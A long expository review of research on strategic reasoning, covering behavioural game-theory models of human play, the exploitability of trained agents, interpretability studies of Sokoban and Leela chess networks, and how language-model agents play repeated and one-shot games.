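Researchers can test how far ahead players look by changing the final stage of a game. In one bargaining game, the first player proposes how to divide $5. If the second player refuses, the amount shrinks and the second player makes a final proposal. If the first player refuses that, both get nothing. A first player who looks two stages ahead and assumes that both care only about money should demand about $3 if the amount would shrink to $2, because the second player could refuse and expect to keep nearly all of the $2. If it would shrink to 50 cents, the first player should demand $4.50. A first player who looks only one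 stage ahead would ignore the difference in the amount remaining.

Goeree and Holt's subjects demanded $2.83 and $3.38 on average, so their demands rose by 55 cents instead of $1.50. The increase rules out a model in which nobody looks at the second stage, but it doesn't measure how far ahead subjects looked. A first player with perfect foresight would also demand less if they expected the second player to refuse an unfair offer, and refusals were common in the version with the higher demands.

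### Scoring predictions

To compare models over many games, researchers usually score each model by its likelihood, which is the probability it gives to all the observed choices together. Nash equilibrium does badly on this measure unless it allows for errors, because a single choice to which it gives zero probability reduces its likelihood to zero. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, found such choices in 82% of the games they studied. They therefore added a fixed probability that a player chooses at random, which they estimated from the data.

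A model with more adjustable parameters is more likely to overfit the data. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the logarithm of the likelihood, L:

- the Akaike criterion uses log L − k, where k is the number of parameters;
- the Bayesian criterion uses log L − (k/2) log n, where n is the number of observations.

With 13,863 observations, a model with four extra parameters must raise the log-likelihood by more than 4 to score better under the Akaike information criterion (AIC), and by more than 19 under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Statisticians usually multiply both scores by −2, which doesn't affect the ranking. Both penalties rely on approximations that hold for very large samples.

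Wright and Leyton-Brown instead estimated each model on some games and tested it on others. They divided the games into ten parts, estimated the parameters on nine and tested them on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. They repeated the whole procedure ten times with different divisions. An earlier version of their work divided individual choices rather than whole games, so the same game could appear in both the estimation and test sets. A flexible model can then do well by learning how often people chose each action in that game.

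### Which models predict first encounters

Wright and Leyton-Brown combined ten published data sets, with 142 two-player games that people played without feedback or repetition. They compared Nash equilibrium with five behavioural models. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models limit how many steps people reason. Quantal response equilibrium and noisy introspection assume that people make an error less often the more it lowers their payoff. Noisy introspection also assumes that people's reasoning about each other becomes noisier at each step. The fifth model, quantal level-k, combines limited steps of reasoning with payoff-sensitive errors.

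Nash equilibrium with errors predicted worse than every behavioural model on all but two of the data sets. Even when the researchers gave it an advantage by choosing the best-fitting equilibrium after seeing the test data, it did significantly worse than quantal level-k on all but four data sets. One of those four came from Goeree and Holt, who had chosen half of their games because equilibrium predicted them well.

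Models of limited reasoning and models of payoff-sensitive errors each predicted better on about half of the data sets, and quantal level-k, which combines the two, predicted best overall. This suggests that people reason only a few steps and make errors less often when those errors would lose them more. But the model's accuracy did not confirm its account of how people think, because the best-fitting values of its five parameters did not match the parameters' intended meanings. Wright and Leyton-Brown found a simpler variant, based on the cognitive hierarchy, that predicted better and had more plausible parameter values.

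A large likelihood ratio can also mislead. One version of the cognitive hierarchy model made the combined data about 10^90 times as likely as random choice did, but over 13,863 choices this requires making each one only about 1.5% more likely on average.

The Poisson cognitive hierarchy model has a single parameter, the mean number of reasoning steps, which earlier researchers had recommended setting to 1.5. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated it to be between 0.51 and 0.59. With a mean of 0.55, the model puts 58% of people at level 0, where they choose at random, compared with 22% when the mean is 1.5. Some of those people may have reasoned well and then made a mistake, since the model has no other way to represent mistakes.

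### A much larger set of games

For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 computer-generated games in which each player had two actions. The 4,900 participants each played 20 games without feedback between games.

No model can predict noisy choices perfectly, so the researchers also trained a neural network on the games and used its accuracy as a practical ceiling. They scored the other models by completeness:

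completeness = (E_random − E_model) / (E_random − E_network)

E is the prediction error. Random choice scores 0% and the network scores 100%. The researchers averaged this score with a similar one based on the share of variation explained.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Level 1, with noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level 2, with noise and beliefs about others' noise that vary by game | 96% |
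| The same, with reasoning levels that also vary by game | 97% |

A level-1 player expects the other to choose at random, so the second model does not use the other player's payoffs. It is a decision-theoretic model with one fixed belief, yet it captures most of what the network can predict. The choice of games partly explains this. In more than half of the types of game that Zhu and colleagues included, one of the participant's two actions gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so the participant does not need to predict the other's choice. They also excluded types with no pure-strategy equilibrium, such as matching pennies.

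The difference between 24% and 82% doesn't measure only how well people predict each other, because Nash equilibrium also assumes that people make no mistakes and aren't averse to risk. If 85% of people choose an action that is better whatever others do, equilibrium identifies the right action but is still off by 15 percentage points, because it predicts that everyone will choose it.

The two most successful models use neural networks to adjust their parameters to each game. Letting the players' own noise vary improved the fit more than letting their beliefs about others' noise vary. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the game affects how well people choose given their beliefs more than it affects how well they predict others. They also built an index of complexity from features such as the number of reasoning steps needed to find the equilibrium and the difficulty of the trade-offs between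 actions. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer and were less sure of their choices when the index was higher, though the correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

A network that can set a different noise level for every game can mask errors in the rest of the model, just as freely chosen beliefs can. Testing on held-out games limits this freedom, because the network has to predict the noise level from each game's payoffs, without data on the choices made in that game.

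### Planners that model planners

In repeated games, people can learn about their opponents. *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games* (Qu, Doshi and Goodie, 2012) fitted interactive POMDPs to data from an experiment in which the two players' payoffs always had the same total. Participants thought they were playing people, but their opponents were programs. A "myopic" program did not reason about the participant, a "predictive" program reasoned one level higher, and a "super-predictive" program one level higher still.

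The model gives each participant a belief about which type of opponent they face. Its Bayesian update raises the probability of the opponent's action under each type to a power γ (here a learning parameter, not a discount factor). A value below 1 means that people learn too little from what they see. Qu and colleagues fitted two versions of this nested model, one of which allows for errors by the opponent, and γ ranged from 0.05 to 0.36 across the two. If an action is ten times as likely under one type as under another, a Bayesian multiplies the odds of the first type by ten, but the fitted models multiply them by only 1.1 to 2.3.

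The researchers compared both versions with weighted fictitious play, which predicts an opponent's next action from how often the opponent took each action before. The table gives the squared errors in predicting participants' achievement scores on held-out data.

| Model | Against myopic programs | Against super-predictive programs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.0041 | 0.4502 |
| Weighted fictitious play | 0.0123 | 0.0082 |
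| Nested model, opponent makes no errors | 0.0025 | 0.0008 |
| Nested model, opponent may make errors | 0.0014 | 0.0009 |

Both nested models beat fictitious play by a wide margin, but they started with more information. They contained the same three types of opponent that the experimenters had programmed, and their initial beliefs came from each participant's first five trials. The comparison didn't include an equilibrium model. The results support the view that people in this game did more than count past moves, but they can't show that people solved anything like an interactive POMDP.

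*Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents* classified children and adults by how they played matching pennies. Many seemed to model their opponent's reasoning, but the choices of many others fitted a simpler rule based only on the previous round.

### One model for everyone

If a model's parameters describe something stable about a person, they should carry over to new games. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2012) estimated the same people's levels of reasoning in two families of games. People's levels were fairly consistent across games in one family but virtually uncorrelated across games in the other. A level estimated from one game may therefore describe how someone approached that game rather than how far they can reason.

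Different models may also fit different people. In *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games*, Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola found that level-k reasoning and quantal response equilibrium could together explain most choices that departed from equilibrium, but each explained the choices of different people. Comparing the two models only on pooled data would therefore favour one that fits many of the participants poorly.

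A model that fits individuals well may still predict the group's behaviour poorly. *Heuristic Centered-Belief Players* (Wolff, 2023) studied simple games in which players have to avoid matching each other. Noisy introspection accounted for about half of the individual observations, yet none of the popular behavioural models predicted the most common pattern in the combined data. Wolff attributes this failure to a kind of behaviour that those models omit. Comparing the existing models only with each other could not have revealed the omission.

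## What agents trained in games do and compute

Researchers who study people have to infer beliefs from choices or ask about them. With a program trained in a game, they can also calculate exactly how much a worst-case opponent would win from it, if the game is not too large. They can also read and change the numbers inside a neural network while it selects a move.

### How exploitable are trained policies?

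Researchers used to compare learning methods either by their exploitability in very small games or by matches between programs in larger ones. Rudolph and colleagues criticise both. In a very small game, a learner repeatedly meets the same few situations and has to get their probabilities almost exactly right, while most situations in a large game are new. Matches are hard to interpret because program A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A.

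They therefore wrote software that calculates exact exploitability for five larger games, usually in 30 to 90 seconds. One is a version of Liar's Dice in which each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and they take turns raising a claim about all four dice until one challenges the other. The other four are two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3 × 3 Hex in which players can't see each other's pieces. (In Hex, each player tries to connect a different pair of opposite edges.) A player who tries to take an occupied cell must pick another in one version of each game and loses the turn in the other. The lost-turn rule lowers the first player's equilibrium payoff in hidden Hex from 1 to 0.38.

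Rudolph and colleagues trained seven methods on each game for 10 million steps per run. They tried 50 random settings of each method's adjustable numbers, such as its step size, and trained each setting from three random starting points. They then retrained the five best settings for each method and game from ten new starting points. This second stage was necessary because the best of 50 settings probably scored well partly by luck. The two stages took 7,000 runs in total.

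| Method | Based on | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG, magnetic mirror descent | Generic policy gradients | Lowest overall, and roughly equal to one another |
| R-NaD | A regularised policy gradient, used in a 2022 paper on the board game Stratego | Close to the lowest in some cases, usually higher |
| NFSP | Fictitious play | Close to the lowest in some cases, usually higher |
| PSRO | Double oracle | Mostly high, but some runs found an equilibrium of hidden Hex |
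| ESCHER | Counterfactual regret minimisation | High in all five games |

Matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking, though NFSP was less competitive in them. Three of the games have more than 10 million information states, so a learner could not have visited every state during a run, and its network had to generalise from those it did visit.

Rudolph and colleagues had predicted this result, so they published every run and invited readers to check how they had tuned the competing methods. They point out that four of the five games are similar and that they tested only one of the dozens of versions of each older approach. Preliminary experiments suggested that all the methods would keep improving after 10 million steps, so longer runs might change the ranking. The generic methods also started with a level of randomness that Sokota and colleagues had already found to work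 well in such games. The experiments are good evidence that simple methods can compete when they are tuned in this way, but they don't rule out the older approaches catching up.

### Why simple methods approach an equilibrium

A generic policy gradient method doesn't calculate an equilibrium or a full best response, so it might seem that agents can do well in games without game theory.

Matching pennies shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose the first player shows heads with probability 1/2 + x and the second with probability 1/2 + y. The first player's expected payoff is 4xy, and the second player's is −4xy. If each player repeatedly changes its probability by 0.05 times the slope of its own payoff, one step gives

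x ← x + 0.2y

y ← y − 0.2x

Each step increases x² + y² by 4%, so the players circle the equilibrium at a growing distance. If they start at x = 0.1 and y = 0, the distance is about 0.22 after 40 steps. If both players also move a tenth of the way back towards tossing a fair coin at each step, x² + y² shrinks by 15% per step, and the distance after 40 steps is 0.004.

Terms that encourage randomness in policy gradient methods have a similar effect to this pull. In matching pennies, the pull leads to the Nash equilibrium, but in most other games some exploitability remains, as it does with a fixed magnet.

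A game-theoretic model can be the best description of a policy even if the designer trained it with what looks like a single-agent learning method. The policy's exploitability doesn't show whether the network reasons about its opponent.

The result also depends on the game being zero-sum. Frick's pricing game is not zero-sum, because the firms can gain together. Firms trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO in the table) learned to charge high prices unconditionally, which was not a best response.

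### Equilibrium methods written by a language model

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaEvolve to try to improve methods that aim directly at an equilibrium. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the best versions. Here the model could change how counterfactual regret minimisation adds up regrets, turns them into a policy and averages the policies. The system scored each program by the exploitability it reached in four small games.

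The researchers compared the resulting algorithm, VAD-CFR, with established versions of the method on these four games and 14 others. After 1,000 iterations, it had the lowest exploitability in 15 of the 18 games and the second or third lowest in the other three.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the algorithm to see which ones mattered. One part tracks how much the regrets fluctuate. Without it, exploitability was typically about seven times as high in the four training games but only 7% higher in the others. Three other parts made a large difference in every game: leaving the first 500 iterations out of the average policy, discarding negative regrets almost immediately, and basing the next policy on a projection of the regrets. When the average included the first 500 iterations, exploitability in the test games was typically about 100 times as high.

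A simpler algorithm with only these three parts was typically 24% less exploitable than VAD-CFR in the test games but about six times as exploitable in the training games. The language model had evidently fitted some of its program to the games that determined its score. The delay is exactly half of the 1,000 iterations, so it may also be fitted to the length of the test.

The language model in this work proposed changes to code rather than playing the games itself. The game theory was in the exploitability score used to select which changes to keep. Some of the games had three or four players, where a low score doesn't protect a player as it would in a two-player zero-sum game.

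### Four ways to examine a network

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. The numbers a layer produces are called activations, and researchers use them to study how the network arrives at its output.

| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Train a small classifier to predict something, such as a future move, from the activations | The activations contain the information, whether or not the network uses it |
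| Patching | Replace some activations with those from a slightly different input | The output depends on what differed in those activations |
| Ablation | Set an activation or a connection to zero | The output depends on that part of the network |
| Steering | Push the activations in a chosen direction | Such a change can alter the output, though the network may not normally work that way |

A successful probe and a successful intervention together don't prove that an agent makes forecasts. Suppose two tit-for-tat players meet, each storing the other's last move and then playing it. The first player's stored move is also the move its opponent will make in the next round, because the opponent will copy what the first player does now. A probe could therefore predict the opponent's next move perfectly from the first player's memory, and changing that memory would change the first player's action,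 even though tit-for-tat doesn't predict anything. To establish that an agent uses a forecast, researchers also need evidence that it evaluates what the forecast implies for its choices.

### A plan on a Sokoban board

The clearest evidence of an internal plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle with no opponent. The player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes. It learned by trial and error, without an explicit model of how actions change the board, and it runs its internal computation three times before every move.

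Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They first trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. The probes predicted these moves far better from the network's activations than from the board itself, so the network had already computed much of what is needed to predict them. Activations at a single square were nearly as informative as those from the surrounding 3 × 3 block, which suggests that the network stores this information square by square.

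Together, these predictions form a map of arrows that usually connects boxes to targets. The map is coarser than a list of moves because it leaves out the order of the pushes and shows only the next push from each square, even if the agent will later push another box from there. There are about 10^30 possible lists of 50 moves in four directions, while the agent only has to keep one of five labels (four directions and "never") per square for each kind of arrow.

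Bush and colleagues decoded the map at successive stages of the computation and saw paths grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. In one example, the network first marked a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers could also steer the agent into forming and carrying out a different plan by changing the activations that represent the plan.

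Researchers disagree about whether the network searches among plans. Bush and colleagues liken the growing paths to a search from both ends. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also reports that the plan affects the agent's actions, but reports no evidence that the network holds several plans at once or compares their values. An abandoned route is weak evidence that the network compares plans, because a network could also repair blocked paths by a local rule without estimating the value of any complete plan.

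*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes parts of the mechanism that builds the plan. It reads the plan directly from particular channels of the network, without relying on a trained probe. It also cites earlier work in which the network solved 4.7% more puzzles when it processed the first position ten times before moving. Extra computation would help a network that extends its plan step by step, whether or not it compares alternatives.

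### Future moves in a chess network

In chess, a plan also has to work against the opponent's replies. Most research on look-ahead in chess networks uses Leela Chess Zero, a program that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Researchers study the network without the search, so any look-ahead has to happen within a single pass through its layers. The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads move information between squares.

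Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of future moves inside the chess network Leela, using puzzles with one winning line. They kept about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count Black's moves as well as White's, so the rook move is the third.

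For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced the activations at one square with those from the changed board. Doing this in layer 10 at the square where the third move lands reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Among squares that weren't the site of the change or the destination of the first or third move, even the most influential had a much smaller average effect, equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

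One attention head often carried information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting that connection to zero had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

The three kinds of evidence support each other. But the puzzles were chosen to require look-ahead, and Leela had solved them all, so the results provide little evidence about how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives.

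*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines and to positions with two promising moves. Patching the destination square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most kinds of puzzle. Cruz also reports look-ahead to the seventh move, but the effect was small, and the probe did only slightly better than on an untrained network.

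For the second test, Cruz found 609 puzzles in which Leela was divided between two first moves. Patching the destination square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This is what we would expect if the network weighs the consequences of both lines.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a related pattern in a newer Leela network. They broke its computation into small components called features, each active in particular situations, and listed the 100 features that most influenced each candidate move. The lists for the network's two top-ranked moves overlapped by only 7% on average. The network therefore seems to evaluate different moves largely in parallel, unlike a conventional program that examines positions one after another.

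### Correct moves that the network doesn't play

A network can look ahead successfully and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out, for each layer, which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped there. In many chess puzzles, including some mates in two, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not.

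Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 such positions and repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on them. The network's activations still represented the future moves of the winning line, and interfering with those activations still lowered the probability of the correct first move. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the positions, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead of the solution. The researchers suspected that the last layers give too much weight to safety.

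To test this, they steered the activations in layer 13 so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the positions. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the share it solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it failed 129 puzzles it had solved before.

Steering in random directions helped much less, which supports the explanation. But the same change also solved about a third of the puzzles for which no layer had found the answer, so it did more than stop the last layers from overriding a correct solution. The threat measurements used formulas from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and the network may represent safety differently.

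Leela learns to imitate the results of its own search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on these positions, it put 93% of its weight on the correct move on average, so the training objective doesn't explain the network's mistakes. The researchers suggest that caution works well in the positions common in training and carries over to rare ones where it doesn't work well.

An observer who had found only the look-ahead mechanism would therefore have predicted the wrong move in thousands of positions. With enough search, the complete program does find the winning moves.

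### Does the network represent the opponent's reply?

A chess planner that looks ahead to its own next move normally has to account for the opponent's reply in between. But Jenner and colleagues found that the squares involved in that reply were much less important than the destination of the third move, the player's own next one. They suggest that the reply may have been obvious in most of their puzzles. They also point out that suppressing the opponent's best reply wouldn't make the first move look any worse. An attack looks at least as good to a planner that overlooks the best defence, so a test that measures how far the attacking move's probability falls could miss a representation of that defence.

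Cruz's probes identified the destinations of the opponent's second and fourth moves with high accuracy, though the opponent's fourth move was harder to decode than the player's own fifth. The probes for the second move also did relatively well on an untrained network, so part of their accuracy comes from the position itself. Patching the opponent's destination squares had no significant direct effect when they differed from the squares of the player's own moves.

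The network may use the reply even when patching has no effect, because it may store the same information in several places. In an example from Lin and colleagues, White can mate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The mate depends on a bishop that protects the queen there, and three features in different layers carry this information. When the researchers cut the relevant connection in all three, the probability of the mating move fell only from 28.75% to 23.35%.

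In the same position, Lin and colleagues found more direct evidence that the network takes the opponent's defences into account. Black's rook on f7 defends the knight on g7, but the knight blocks it from defending the pawn on h7. One feature is active on squares that an opposing rook defends along its row, and here it was active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook also defended the pawn, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%.

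This is stronger evidence than a probe because the network's output changed in the direction a real defender would justify. However, it comes from one position, and the feature was active on only 24% of the squares that fit its description. Whether a square is defended depends on what the opponent could do, but the network could use that fact in its evaluation, much as people do when they first play a new game, without working out what the opponent will do next.

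These experiments also can't distinguish a forecast of the opponent's likely move from a calculation of the opponent's best move. Leela learned by playing against itself, so its opponent's likely move in training was usually also the best move the program could find. The puzzles make the two even harder to separate because the replies are often forced. Researchers would need positions where a particular kind of opponent predictably makes a mistake, and then check whether the network represents the mistake or the best reply.

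The version of Leela studied by Cruz and by Jenner and colleagues can't adapt to a particular opponent. Its only input is the current position, so it gives the same probabilities against a beginner as against a grandmaster. If it contains a model of the opponent, that model must predict the same replies in a given position whoever is playing. The program DBS, by contrast, re-estimated its opponent's strategy during a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Researchers looking for beliefs about a particular opponent would do better to study a network that receives the history of play and is trained against opponents with different habits.

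## How language-model agents treat other players and distant goals

A language model receives a game as text. The prompt usually contains the rules, all the moves so far and a request for the next one, so the model can adapt to a particular opponent, which the chess networks could not do. Most experiments use short games like those in earlier sections.

### Forecasts that don't change the move

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had five models play ten-round games, and GPT-4 did best overall. It did poorly in a version of the concert game, where a player earns 10 points for meeting at its own favourite event, 7 for meeting at the other player's, and nothing if the two don't meet. GPT-4's partner alternated between the two events, as people often do. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so it averaged 5 points a round instead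 of the 8.5 it would have earned by alternating with its partner.

When asked for its partner's next move, GPT-4 correctly predicted the partner's alternation from the fifth round on, but it didn't act on these predictions. It started to alternate only when it had to write down a prediction before choosing. In an earlier version of the study by Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), it began alternating in the sixth round under this condition. A correct forecast in a model's output therefore doesn't prove that the forecast guides the model's choices.

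In Akata and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiments, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a player that defected once and then always cooperated. This looks like the grim strategy, but it is also the best response to that player, because defecting earned 10 points a round and cooperating earned 8. When told in advance what the player would do, GPT-4 defected in every round. It went back to cooperating when told instead that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

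In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in a 150-round inspection game, where an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the employee's expectations. In one condition, the researchers asked the model to predict the employer's choice and then used the prediction to select the best reply.

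| Employee | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested |

GPT-5 did about as well as human participants, and so did GPT-4.1 when it made predictions. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, yet both models earned much more when they predicted first, so accurate predictions can't explain their gains. Groups that changed their action more often also earned more, which suggests that predicting first may have helped by breaking up repetitive play that the employer could exploit.

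Sohail and colleagues also fitted several models to the players' choices. The best fit was a model in which the employee anticipates their own influence on the employer. It fitted better than models that learn only from rewards, only predict the employer's behaviour from past choices, or randomise in fixed equilibrium proportions.

In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to opponents of three levels and scored higher than people did, though the comparison favoured GPT-5 because people had only three seconds for each move. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reported a conflicting finding. Among the six models it tested, those trained to reason at length did well when the best move was obvious from the payoffs, but had trouble inferring and adapting to an opponent's strategy.

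### Two copies in a crisis

In a game played once, a model has no past moves to learn from. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to turn entries in a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios structured as simple two-player games. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same decision. Other scenarios are versions of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Each does best by driving straight while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst result for both.

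Each of fifteen models played against a copy of itself. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the two copies reached the highest possible joint payoff.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt | Concert game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 84% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 79% | 31% | 57% |
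| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% | 50% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 57% | 47% |

A low score means different things in different games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so Grok 4.1 Fast almost always played the equilibrium strategy. In the stag hunt, hunting hares is also an equilibrium, but a worse one. In the concert game, the models on average did no better than two players tossing coins, who would meet half of the time.

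The wording of a scenario changed the results considerably. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, equilibrium outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken rose by 7.7 percentage points on average, and outcomes with the best joint payoff fell by 10.6. When given only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, the models chose the equilibrium about 91% of the time. They may have recognised the game and given the textbook answer. But the stories also mention moral costs and accidental escalation, so a model that cooperates in a story may be maximising a utility that includes factors missing from the numerical payoffs.

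Some apparent coordination came from the order of the options. In games where the players only had to make the same choice, the models succeeded 85% of the time, often by picking whichever option came first. When the researchers shuffled the options, success fell by 10.5 percentage points. The language of the prompt can also affect cooperation. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o tended to cooperate more in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when prompted in French than in Arabic or Mandarin Chinese.

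Attempts to help the models showed most clearly how they treated the other player. In Chicken, Cobben and colleagues let six models exchange messages or make contracts before choosing. When told that the other player would swerve, the models often drove straight. Crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts. The models treated the assurance as a forecast and didn't account for the other player having received one too.

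A mediator who privately recommended an action to each player worked much better, raising the share of outcomes with the best joint payoff by 31 percentage points across all the games. The recommendations came from a shared random device, as in a correlated equilibrium, so the players did not have to predict each other.

### Textbook games and new ones

Language models' training data includes many analyses of the prisoner's dilemma, the "two thirds of the average" game and similar games, so a good answer may simply repeat one of them. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a comparison in which leading models guessed about 18 in the "two thirds" game and people guessed about 37. A guess of 18 lies between levels 2 and 3 and is closer to equilibrium than the human guesses, but the best guess against people who average 37 would be about 25.

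*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models reason about repeated games instead of remembering them. Its evidence is that the models in its prisoner's dilemma tournaments faced new situations, played in different styles, and wrote explanations that responded to their opponents' behaviour. The different styles are weak evidence, since models could also have remembered different strategies. Renaming the moves, as Akata and colleagues did, doesn't rule out memory either, because a model can still recognise a famous game from its payoffs.

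Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, removed these clues by drawing the payoffs of zero-sum games at random. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that answered textbook games perfectly, giving it four attempts at each new game and counting a success if the best attempt had low exploitability. It succeeded on 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Always playing the action with the best worst case succeeded on 72% of the two-action games.

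Showing the model three solved examples reduced its success on the smallest games to 10%. It did much better after training on many solved games with two or three actions, succeeding on 61% of games with five actions, or 33% counting only the first attempt. Such networks can therefore learn to approximate equilibria, but the original model's perfect score on known games was not evidence that it could do so.

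Larger models do better on unfamiliar games when they know how their opponent reasons. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) designed games in which each level of reasoning, up to about ten, leads to a different move. In one game, two players each ask for between 50 and 70 points and receive what they ask for. Asking for exactly 2 less than the other player earns a bonus of 24, and asking for 1 less earns a bonus of 8. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

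In another game, five players sit in a ring, and the moves for successive levels of reasoning are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and so on, so a model can't find them by subtracting the same number each time. Zhang and Sarkar either described the opponent's level of reasoning to the model or let it look up 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table shows how often the models chose the move one level above their opponent.

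| Game | Claude Sonnet 4.6, level described | Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, level described | All four, past moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for points | 49% | 89–91% | 81–91% |
| Five-player ring | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54% | 88–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing 20 points | 49% | 84–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

The high scores in the middle column are hard to explain by recall, because the models are unlikely to have seen these games. The models could work out a long chain of best responses, but they didn't have to decide how far the opponent would reason.

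Sonnet usually stopped one level short once the opponent's level exceeded about four. At that point the prompts also switched from describing the opponent's reasoning in words to giving its level as a number, so Sonnet may have misread the number rather than reached the limit of its reasoning. Either way, it earns much less by stopping short. Against an opponent who asks for 60, asking for 58 earns 82, while also asking for 60 earns only 60.

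The scoring probably exaggerates the apparent failure to learn from past moves in the last column. The simulated opponents made errors, and the best response to a player who makes errors may differ from the best response to that player's most common move. In the game of dividing 20 points, both players receive their demands if these add up to 20 or less. Otherwise, the player with the lower demand gets 80% of it and the other gets nothing.

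Under Zhang and Sarkar's formula for errors, a level-5 opponent demands 15 only 49% of the time and usually demands less the rest of the time. They count 14 as the correct move, which would earn 5.5 on average against this opponent. Demanding 12 would earn 8.4, but it counts as wrong even if the scoring allows a difference of one level. In the game of asking for points, by contrast, a level-5 opponent makes its intended move 93% of the time, and the models scored well. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether a model misjudged the opponent or allowed for its errors.

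### What the written reasoning shows

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can check how they describe the opponent. Sometimes a model describes the other player as a strategist with its own payoffs. For instance, one model in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* wrote that its opponent's best strategy was to defect. Other times, the model mainly predicts that a pattern in past moves will continue.

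Zhang and Sarkar counted how often models that had seen only past moves wrote that the opponent was reasoning about the model's choice. Sonnet did so in 6% of trials, Qwen in 28%, Gemma in 39% and DeepSeek in 66%. All four made the expected move more often in those trials. DeepSeek, for example, made it in 21% of them and 10% of the others. The extra reasoning may not have caused the improvement, because such statements may be more common in easier games.

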